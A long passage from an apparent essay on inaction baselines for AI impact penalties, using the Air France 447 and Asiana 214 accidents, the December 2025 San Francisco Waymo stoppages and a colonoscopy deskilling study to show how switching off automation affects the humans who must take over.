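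*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* studied startle more directly. Pilots in a simulator had to respond to sounds while they dealt with in-flight events. The more startled they were, the more their responses slowed. But the events that startled pilots most, on average, were not the ones that slowed them most, perhaps because the events also differed in workload.

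Startle is a good explanation for the first few seconds of the accident, but it doesn't explain the next four minutes well. BEA similarly finds the initial nose-up input fairly easy to understand, but not its persistence. It suggests that the input may have persisted because the pilot was concentrating on the roll, or on the speed and the messages. He had also wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time before the autopilot disconnected, and may have carried out that plan without fully intending to.

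The quality of the human response in a rollout therefore changes over time. Someone who performs badly for five seconds and then recovers is very different from someone who settles on a wrong explanation in those five seconds and keeps acting on it.

### Which flying skills fade

Air France had given both copilots simulator training on unreliable speed readings within the six months before the accident. In that exercise the aircraft was below 10,000 feet, no warning messages appeared and the pilots were expecting the failure. Their practice with stalls had also been at low altitude, with a warning they knew was coming. They had no practice in flying by hand at cruising altitude, because the autopilot always flew the aircraft there.

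*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' skills. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. During the arrival, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments with both systems off, and on none with the autopilot on. They strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 7 of 48 assignments with both systems off and on 4 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

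The pilots did much worse when they had to do the thinking that the automation normally does. When the researchers took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of where the aircraft is on its route and what comes next, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for aborting the landing by about two nautical miles or more, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. The pilots could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what to do next.

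One test was close to the situation on flight 447. The researchers blocked the simulated speed sensors, so that every speed display was wrong, and turned off the system that would have warned the pilots of this. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 checked other instruments. Yet 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others between 4 and 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power.

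Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that people keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because it had 16 pilots and no measurement from before they got used to automation. Some pilots might be less attentive even without an autopilot. Also, unlike a real copilot, the simulated one gave no advice.

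Hand-eye skills may also decline without practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing using only the basic instruments. They found that the pilots' level of practice and training affected how well they flew.

The difference between the two kinds of skill limits how far the driving studies apply to other systems. A driver who takes over usually has to brake or steer, which she has done thousands of times. But when the system also tracks the situation and diagnoses faults, the person who takes over needs the skills that seem to fade fastest. The same problem arises when doctors lose an AI aid.

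### Fourteen crews that kept control

The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them. In 12, the controls changed to alternate law for the rest of the flight, and the stall warning sounded in nine. In one case the readings were wrong for 3 minutes and 20 seconds without a break, far longer than the initial loss on flight 447. All 13 crews kept control. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft's altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

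They succeeded even though BEA found no sign that any of them had carried out the procedure for unreliable speed, which included setting the nose at a fixed angle. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. Most kept the aircraft in roughly the attitude it already had, or descended. Almost all of the crews that heard the stall warning thought it was irrelevant.

BEA describes one more case separately because BEA had no report from the crew. In November 2003, on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the nose reached 13 degrees. This start looks very much like flight 447's, but each time the warning sounded, the pilots pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

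With the TAM flight, that makes 14 crews that kept control and one that did not. This does not mean that one crew in 15 would crash. BEA left out several other events for lack of data, while a crash that kills 228 people is always on record, so the true rate is probably lower. But 14 successes are also weaker evidence of safety than they look. If one crew in ten lost control after such a failure, the chance that 14 crews in a row would keep it is

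0.9¹⁴ ≈ 23%

A rollout that simulated only the most likely human response would show the aircraft flying on to Paris. To include the crash, the rollout has to simulate many possible responses and average the results. Fourteen incident reports are too few to estimate how much weight the crash should get in that average.

### Who was responsible

A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. It found that the companies had made mistakes, but that there was no proof these had caused the crash. After a second trial, an appeal court convicted both on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (CNA, *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*).

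The accusations concerned decisions made long before the flight. According to the Associated Press article *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*, Air France was accused of not training its pilots for iced-up sensors, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines about them. An AP investigation had found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of sensor from at least 2002. Both companies deny criminal liability and say they will appeal to France's highest court.

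The appeal court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* quotes the presiding judge as saying that the lower court had ignored the causal chain in which the pilots acted. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* describes a wide gap between the court's view and the BEA report, which focused mainly on the pilots' actions.

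The BEA does not assign blame, but much of its evidence supports the court's wider view. It found that other crews had also failed to use the procedure, training did not prepare pilots for the real failure, and the cockpit gave them no clear diagnosis. "Solely" is harder to defend as a description of the causes. After similar failures, 14 other crews kept control, four of them also flying for Air France, so what the pilots did clearly made a difference. But only the companies could have made a crash less likely for every crew at once, by replacing the probes sooner or training pilots differently.

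An impact penalty with a stop-now baseline would assign zero impact to the autopilot's disconnection at 2:10:05, as it would to any other stop. Both of the futures it compares would start with the crew's lack of practice and the vulnerable probes, so comparing those futures could not reveal either problem.

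## Asiana 214: the autothrottle stays idle

On 6 July 2013, three Asiana Airlines pilots were approaching San Francisco in a Boeing 777. Their autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to keep the aircraft at a chosen speed, was on but had stopped controlling the speed. They got no warning like the alarm the Air France 447 pilots heard when their autopilot disconnected. They were counting on the autothrottle, and the engines stayed at idle for 70 seconds. The aircraft slowed, sank and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

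Asiana 214 is among the accidents that most closely resemble the case of an AI that does nothing. The day was clear, and the automation worked as Boeing had designed it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). James Albright published long extracts on his website for pilots, including the times, heights and speeds.

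### How the autothrottle let go

The captain flying the aircraft had about 9,700 flying hours, but only 45 in a 777. The instructor beside him knew the 777 well but had never flown as an instructor. A first officer watched from a third seat. The radio signal that normally guides pilots down to that runway was out of service, so the captain had to judge the descent by eye, which he had never done in a 777 outside a simulator.

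Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the autothrottle added power to climb.

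The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. When a pilot overrides the autothrottle in this mode, it switches to HOLD and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The word HOLD appeared at the top of each pilot's main display, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

The pilots then nearly undid the mistake. The autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both flight directors had been off at the same moment, but the instructor switched off the captain's and left his own on.

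| Time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 ft | 169 knots | Captain disconnects the autopilot; HOLD begins four seconds later |
| 11:26:38 | 1,300 ft | 165 knots | Captain sets a target speed of 137 knots |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | Aircraft reaches its target speed with the engines at idle |
| 11:27:24 | 331 ft | 130 knots | Aircraft drops below the correct glide path |
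| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Runway lights show that it is far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | A caution chime sounds |
| 11:27:43 | about 90 ft | 110 knots | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 11:27:47 | 39 ft | 103 knots | Speed reaches its minimum |
| 11:27:50 | – | 106 knots | Aircraft hits the seawall |

The instructor called "go around", the instruction to abandon the landing and climb away, about two seconds before impact.

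### Seventy seconds at idle

The autothrottle's stopping made almost no difference for the first 42 seconds. The aircraft was flying faster than its target speed, so a working autothrottle would also have kept the power at or near idle. The only sign available to the pilots was the word HOLD. A rollout that simulated 30 seconds of inaction from 11:26:33 would have shown almost no deviation from normal flight.

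The two possible flights diverged at 500 feet, when a working autothrottle would have added power. The instructor took about another 17 seconds to notice that the speed was low. He remembered seeing 120 knots at around 200 feet, which fits the flight data, and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He pushed the levers forward about 11 seconds later. The 70 seconds therefore divide into

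42 s (no visible effect) + 17 s (visible but unnoticed) + 11 s (noticed but not corrected)

Tests indicated that the aircraft would probably have avoided hitting the ground if the crew had started the go-around 11 seconds before impact. They started it about 7 seconds before. To start it in time, they had about 66 seconds after HOLD began, but only 24 after the speed fell below target and 7 after the instructor noticed. An announcement when HOLD began, at 11:26:33, would have let them use all 66 seconds.

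The low-speed alert chimed at about the last moment when a go-around could have worked, so the pilots had no time to react. Its designers had intended it for cruising flight, when an aircraft has plenty of height. The NTSB called for an alert that also accounts for the aircraft's height and how long the engines take to respond.

William Bramble, who investigated the human factors in the accident for the NTSB, explained why the pilots took so long to notice the falling speed (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). People look where they expect to find something that needs their attention, and these pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. They were also busy with the landing clearance, the checklist and the glide path. The captain did not register the low speed for at least 24 seconds. He was afraid that he would fail his training flight if the runway lights showed he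 was far too low, so he raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

He also lost a cue that he could have felt in his hands. Pilots normally trim an aircraft, adjusting it so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the controls. The captain had not done so, and was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at approach speed. Bramble points out that this makes a few more pounds harder to feel.

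The last 11 seconds need a different explanation, because by then the instructor roughly understood the problem. The investigators blamed surprise, poor communication and confusion about roles, since each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting a go-around. Drivers on the Swedish test track who saw the obstacle waited for the car to brake, but the pilots could also wait for each other.

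### What makes an idle machine surprising

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) studies events in which a machine does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. In their account, the operator's understanding of the machine gradually diverges from what it is doing, and she notices only when the results appear. This is more likely when she has an incomplete model of how the machine works, gets weak feedback about its current mode, or faces a combination of modes she has rarely or never seen before.

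The same action can have different effects in different modes. In a mode error, a person does what would be right if the machine were in the mode they think it is in. When the captain pulled the nose up to get back to the glide path, he was relying on the autothrottle to add power, which it would have done in its speed mode.

The captain misunderstood the autothrottle. He told investigators that it always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again once he let go of the levers. He also expected it to add full power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as the Airbus he had flown before would have done. The 777 had a similar protection, called wake-up, which engaged the autothrottle if the speed stayed too low for a second, but it did not work in HOLD. Roger Cox, who led the operational part of the NTSB investigation, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight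 path management* that the captain's training slides left out this exception, and that the simulator session demonstrating wake-up did not show it either. The demonstration may have made the captain's misunderstanding worse, because he had seen the protection work.

The feedback was weak because the main sign that the autothrottle was idle was that the thrust levers didn't move. On a 777, the levers move when the autothrottle changes the power, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel it working. Albright suspects that the captain's hand was elsewhere, but even a pilot who felt the levers at rest would have had to realise that they should have been moving by then. The mode label was explicit, although Albright thinks it was easy to miss among everything else on the display.

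The combination of modes was also unusual. It required the captain to select flight level change during a descent, with the target altitude above the aircraft, and then override the autothrottle by hand. The instructor also had to leave one flight director on. Each step is simple, but a pilot could fly for years without encountering all of them on one approach. Testing each mode separately would not have shown the crew, or an AI modelling them, how the aircraft would behave.

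### How often pilots are surprised

De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots about such events in *Automation surprise* (2017). The pilots averaged about three a year, and the consequences were rarely serious. Fewer than 10 per cent of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. If those cases are typical, automation surprises put the average pilot in such a state less than once every three years.

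Most surprises end with the pilot correcting the problem. But the survey covers all kinds of automation surprise, including unwanted actions, so it does not measure how pilots respond when a system goes idle. It also relies on pilots' memories and can count only the surprises they noticed. If the Asiana captain had added power at 400 feet for some other reason, he might have landed without learning that the autothrottle was in HOLD. A survey would then have missed the event, even though he had been relying on an idle autothrottle until he added power.

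A second paper from 2017, *Models of Automation surprise*, used a field survey to compare two explanations of automation surprise. The first attributes it to an individual pilot's thinking, judged against how the pilot should have thought. In the second, people make sense of a situation together, using their colleagues and equipment. The survey data fitted the second explanation well. The Asiana flight fits it too, because the captain selected the new mode without announcing it, just as the instructor was dealing with the flaps. A forecast that models each pilot separately would miss the effect of the captain not announcing the change.

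### Poor flying or a design that hid its inactivity

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, the captain unintentionally deactivated the speed control, nobody monitored the speed adequately and the go-around came too late. The board listed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described inadequately, as a contributing factor. It also listed non-standard communication, the captain's training in visual approaches, the instructor's supervision and fatigue.

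Thomas (2014) reported in *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* that Boeing rejected the criticism of its automation. Boeing's submission to the investigation pointed to the "numerous cues" that the crew had, according to AIN (2014), an aviation news service. Cox is puzzled that nobody acted, since the runway was in full view and the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal power at 500 feet. Asiana accepted that its pilots had failed to monitor the speed but, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, argued that they had reasonably relied on the autothrottle. KQED also reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash.

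Robert Sumwalt, one of the four board members, filed a statement partly agreeing with the report and partly dissenting. He thought that the crash began with the captain expecting the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do, and that this misunderstanding was common. In 2010, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed to find that a Boeing 787's autothrottle did not maintain speed in HOLD. The 787's autothrottle used essentially the same logic as the 777's. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787 manuals but not to the 777 manuals. A ground instructor at Asiana had encountered the behaviour three times and told his students about it, but he called it an anomaly.

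The board made recommendations on training and documentation, but in a later article for Informa Markets, Sumwalt recalls losing a 3–1 vote on asking Boeing to redesign the wake-up logic. AVweb's *NTSB* quotes the acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". His statement is consistent with both explanations, since he blames the pilots for their reliance without saying why they understood so little.

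For a forecast, the two sides' evidence bears on different probabilities. Sumwalt's examples suggest that a pilot chosen at random might well have held the captain's false belief. Boeing's argument concerns what follows from that belief, and the same examples support it. The test pilot and the ground instructor both encountered an autothrottle that let the speed fall, and both evidently recovered. A false belief about HOLD was probably common but seldom fatal. It became fatal when the crew was also tired, busy, too high and unsure who was in charge.

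Either better flying or better automation would have prevented this accident. It is hard to defend a low-speed protection that stops working without an audible alert while the autothrottle is still on.

### Switched off or apparently on

The human part of an inaction rollout, P(h | s), gives the probability of each thing a person might do. After Asiana 214, it makes sense to split it by what she believes:

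P(h | s) = Σ_b P(b | s) · P(h | b, s)

Here b is the pilot's belief about the system, such as that it is working or has stopped. She can respond to the system's real state only through what she perceives of it. Two versions of inaction can leave the thrust levers equally still but lead to different outcomes, because in one of them she learns that she is in charge of the speed.

Suppose that a crew fails to correct the speed in time on 0.1 per cent of approaches when it knows that the autothrottle has stopped, and on 10 per cent when it believes that it is working. Suppose also that 98 per cent of crews know after an announced stop, but only 30 per cent after a switch to HOLD. (These numbers are invented.) The probabilities of failure are

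announced stop: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.3%

HOLD: 0.30 × 0.1% + 0.70 × 10% ≈ 7%

The pilots are equally skilled and the engines are idle in both cases, but the risk is more than 20 times as high when the autothrottle appears to be working.

On the 777, a disconnected autothrottle also behaved differently from one that was connected but idle. If a pilot disconnected it with the button on the levers, wake-up could still engage it when the speed fell too low. If it was connected but in HOLD, wake-up was unavailable and the autothrottle did nothing. The investigators found that wake-up would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident. Krakovna and colleagues treat a no-op as equivalent to switching the agent off for one step, but during this landing a disconnected autothrottle would have been safer than an idle one.

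Sumwalt writes that Boeing changed the logic a few years later, so the autothrottle now wakes up even in HOLD. If so, the captain's belief about low-speed protection would be correct today, and a baseline with an autothrottle in HOLD would depend much less on whether the pilots understand HOLD.

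## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: driverless cars stop in traffic

The drivers and pilots in the earlier cases were at the controls when their automation stopped. A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so a person has to take over through a data link or walk up to the car. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times.

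On the last Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E helped leave up to 130,000 customers without electricity, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic signals went dark.

### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then crosses in turn. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote assistance worker to confirm that it is safe to cross. The worker advises the car but does not steer it, and the car stays where it is until the answer arrives.

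In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how this arrangement broke down. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

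Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure is the company's own and doesn't show how long the cars waited before crossing.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, so a car that stopped three times is counted three times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

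Before Waymo explained what had happened, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered this too in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but also speculated that managing the queue of requests badly could cause longer delays than a shortage of workers alone. He noticed in pictures that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which they got answers might have mattered. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account fits his view, since each car that waited for an answer was doing what its designers intended.

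### Who had to respond

Remote workers were the first people responsible for helping the stopped cars. As of February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). That is about one worker for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

Passengers had to decide whether to stay in the stopped cars. One passenger, Michele Riva, was a minute from home when his car stopped without warning in front of a busy intersection. He tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, then gave up and walked. Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them use their own judgement.

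Police officers were already directing traffic at some intersections. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) uses records from the fire, police and emergency departments to show that city staff also had to deal with the stopped cars. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

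Fire department records identify three cases in which a Waymo got in the way of an emergency response:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to let other units in.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
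- At about 5:43 pm, a Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue while a fire unit was trying to reach a burning building. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 pm. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, reports five such messages in three hours. The co-chief executive replied at 8:24 pm that all locations were clear.

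SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car by hand, but the city had records of at least four. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved another 62 cars.

These records probably miss many incidents, because staff were too busy to write them down. SFMTA also concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. The three fire department cases are the best evidence, because each involves a particular car in the way at a known place and time.

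### Standing still in traffic

Standing still on a road is an action that affects everyone behind, so a waiting car is not the no-op it appears to be. Unlike a robot that stands still next to a vase and leaves it as it was, the Waymo on Grant Avenue closed a street to a fire crew.

The stop-now baseline leaves out those effects because it assigns zero impact to doing nothing, even when the car is stopped in front of an ambulance. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, it penalizes the car for pulling aside, because the ambulance then arrives earlier than if the car had stayed put.

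The blockage does show up when compared with the other two baselines. In the never-deployed world, there is no Waymo on that street. In the idle-from-start world, if the count starts in the morning, the car is still in its depot. The ambulance might meet a traffic jam in either world, but the drivers in it could make room for a siren.

The fallback manoeuvre that UN rules prescribe for motorways also ends with a stopped car, but one with a driver on board who can move it. Smith has argued for years that engineers should set a minimum standard for where an automated car may come to rest. He thinks a system that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not should count as Level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Anyone designing a safe no-op for a robotaxi would therefore have to specify where the car stops.

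### Ten workers and 300 requests

A rollout that predicts what happens after a robotaxi stops must include how long the car waits for help. The obvious way to estimate this is to measure how long single cars wait on ordinary days.

Suppose that a company has 10 remote workers, that each clears one request a minute, and that a car on an ordinary day gets its answer after one minute. (These numbers are invented.) Then 300 cars ask for help at the same moment. The workers clear ten requests a minute, so the last cars wait

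300 / 10 = 30 minutes

and the average wait is

(1 + 2 + … + 30) / 30 = 15.5 minutes

Of the 300 cars, 290 stand still for two minutes or more. A forecast based on single stops would predict one minute for each car, however many ordinary days of data it used. A forecast that allowed for occasional slow answers but treated the cars as independent would also be wrong. If one request in a hundred normally takes two minutes or more, it would predict only about three slow answers among the 300 cars.

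In a blackout, the cars also ask again, because the next signal may be dark too. Suppose that each car drives for D minutes after an answer before it makes its next request. If the workers are never idle, each car gets an answer once every 30 minutes, so the wait is

W = 30 − D

With D = 10, each car stands still for 20 minutes out of every 30. With D = 60, the formula no longer applies, because the workers are busy only about half the time and a car waits about a minute. The same ten workers can keep up easily for hours, then fall far behind when the cars start sending requests more often. This would explain why Waymo's cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm. The timing does not confirm the explanation, though, because Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent, and traffic may also have changed during the afternoon.

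The blackout that stopped the cars also made the people who could have moved them in person busier than usual. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, against a daily average of 507, and 911 operators received over 40 per cent more than on an average day. Most of those calls had nothing to do with Waymo.

In the rollout, the state s must therefore include how many other cars are waiting and how many people are free to help. The designer also has to decide whose inaction the baseline describes. If each car calculates its own penalty, its baseline is a world where only that car stops, and the one-minute wait is about right. But if doing nothing means switching off the software that drives every car, all 300 cars stop together, and the forecast has to use the 30-minute queue.

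### What changed in 2026

Waymo told the regulator that it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. In the invented example with D = 10, the company would need 28 workers to answer every car within about a minute, but the original ten would be just enough if the cars drove for 30 minutes between requests.

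At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and described better training for its hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would expand its capacity to respond. According to KQED, Waymo also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

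The hotline problem predated the blackout, which Waymo had called a novel challenge. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. The city now wants state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises, and data on where and for how long cars stop. City agencies also plan to develop common emergency protocols with a federal grant.

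California adopted new rules on 28 April, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, which a 2024 state law also required from July. Local officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the cars must leave within two minutes. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue notices for traffic violations, and manufacturers must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Companies must also report more about cars that become immobilised.

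The 30-second rule would have spared the dispatchers their time on hold, but it would not by itself have cleared Grant Avenue, since someone who answers the phone immediately may still be unable to move the car. The two-minute rule is closer to what a baseline needs because it limits how long the car may stay in the way.

Outsiders still can't calculate the queue for a real fleet. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

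### Later stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan

On 4 July 2026, traffic, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped around a dozen Waymos in San Francisco. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026), some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out, and roadside crews and tow trucks had to remove cars.

A much larger stoppage had happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. A police officer said in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on busy roads. The police reported no injuries, although Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some stayed inside for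 nearly two hours.

According to The Republic, one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. That estimate may have been reasonable if only one car had broken down.

The Wuhan stoppage probably had a different cause from the one in San Francisco. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese report published 100 days later, attributes it to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were, as programmed. If that is right, more remote workers would not have helped, because they could not have connected to the cars.

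China suspended new robotaxi licences in April and had resumed authorisations by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car that loses its connection or its remote help to handle the situation with its own systems. A car that met this standard would need fewer rescuers, but it would have to keep making decisions without the people who normally advise it.

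## Doctors and problem solvers after an AI aid is removed

Unlike passengers in a stalled robotaxi, who have to wait for help, a doctor who loses an AI aid during an examination is already doing the job, and she can usually see that the aid is off. It is uncertain how well she works without it, and whether she works as well as she would have if she had never used it.

Accident investigators could not measure this, because nobody knows how the same pilots would have flown after a career without autopilots. Researchers who study AI aids can come closer. They compare people who have lost the aid with people who never had it, or with the same people before they had it. In doing so they estimate the gap between the never-deployed baseline and the stop-now baseline:

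gap = Q(never deployed) − Q(stop now)

Q is how well people do the task alone in each world. If the gap is positive, using the AI has left people worse at working alone than they would otherwise have been. A designer who uses records from before the AI arrived to fill in a stop-now rollout assumes that the gap is zero.

### Four Polish colonoscopy centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can analyse the video and mark anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

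*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the examination, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it.

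The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

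Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a difference of −6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6). If the AI caused the whole drop, then in about 60 of every 1,000 people examined without it, the doctors found no adenoma where they would have found one a few months earlier.

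The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination in both periods, and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six). They still reached the far end of the large bowel in about 99 per cent of examinations. Any decline was therefore in spotting less advanced growths, not in handling the instrument. The airline pilots similarly kept their hand-eye skills better than their ability to keep track of the flight.

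### What else changed that winter

The trial randomised which days had AI, but only once the software was in place. It did not randomise the before-and-after comparison, so the six-point difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed between that autumn and that winter.

Patients examined after the AI arrived were slightly younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after the AI arrived. Without the adjustment, the odds were 27 per cent lower, so age and sex do not explain the decline. But the centres had no recorded reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the analysis could not fully adjust for differences in why patients were examined.

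The centres were also busier. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever software they had been using. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that the study did not report how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. That figure would have helped test Osmani's explanation.

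According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Chance would also produce this pattern, since a centre with an unusually high detection rate in autumn is likely to have a rate closer to its average in winter.

The examinations with AI offer another clue. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives their detection rate as 25.3 per cent (186 of 734), so there are three rates to compare:

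- 28.4 per cent without AI, before the software arrived
- 25.3 per cent with AI, after it arrived
- 22.4 per cent without AI, after it arrived

Taken at face value, these rates mean that whether the AI improves detection depends on the baseline. It raises detection by 2.9 percentage points against the stop-now baseline, but lowers it by 3.1 points against the never-deployed baseline, using the autumn rate as a stand-in. A randomised trial in those centres that winter would have shown a benefit, even though detection had been higher before the software was introduced. Yuichi Mori, the senior researcher, raised the possibility that earlier trials had the same problem, because using AI on other days may have made doctors worse at working without it.

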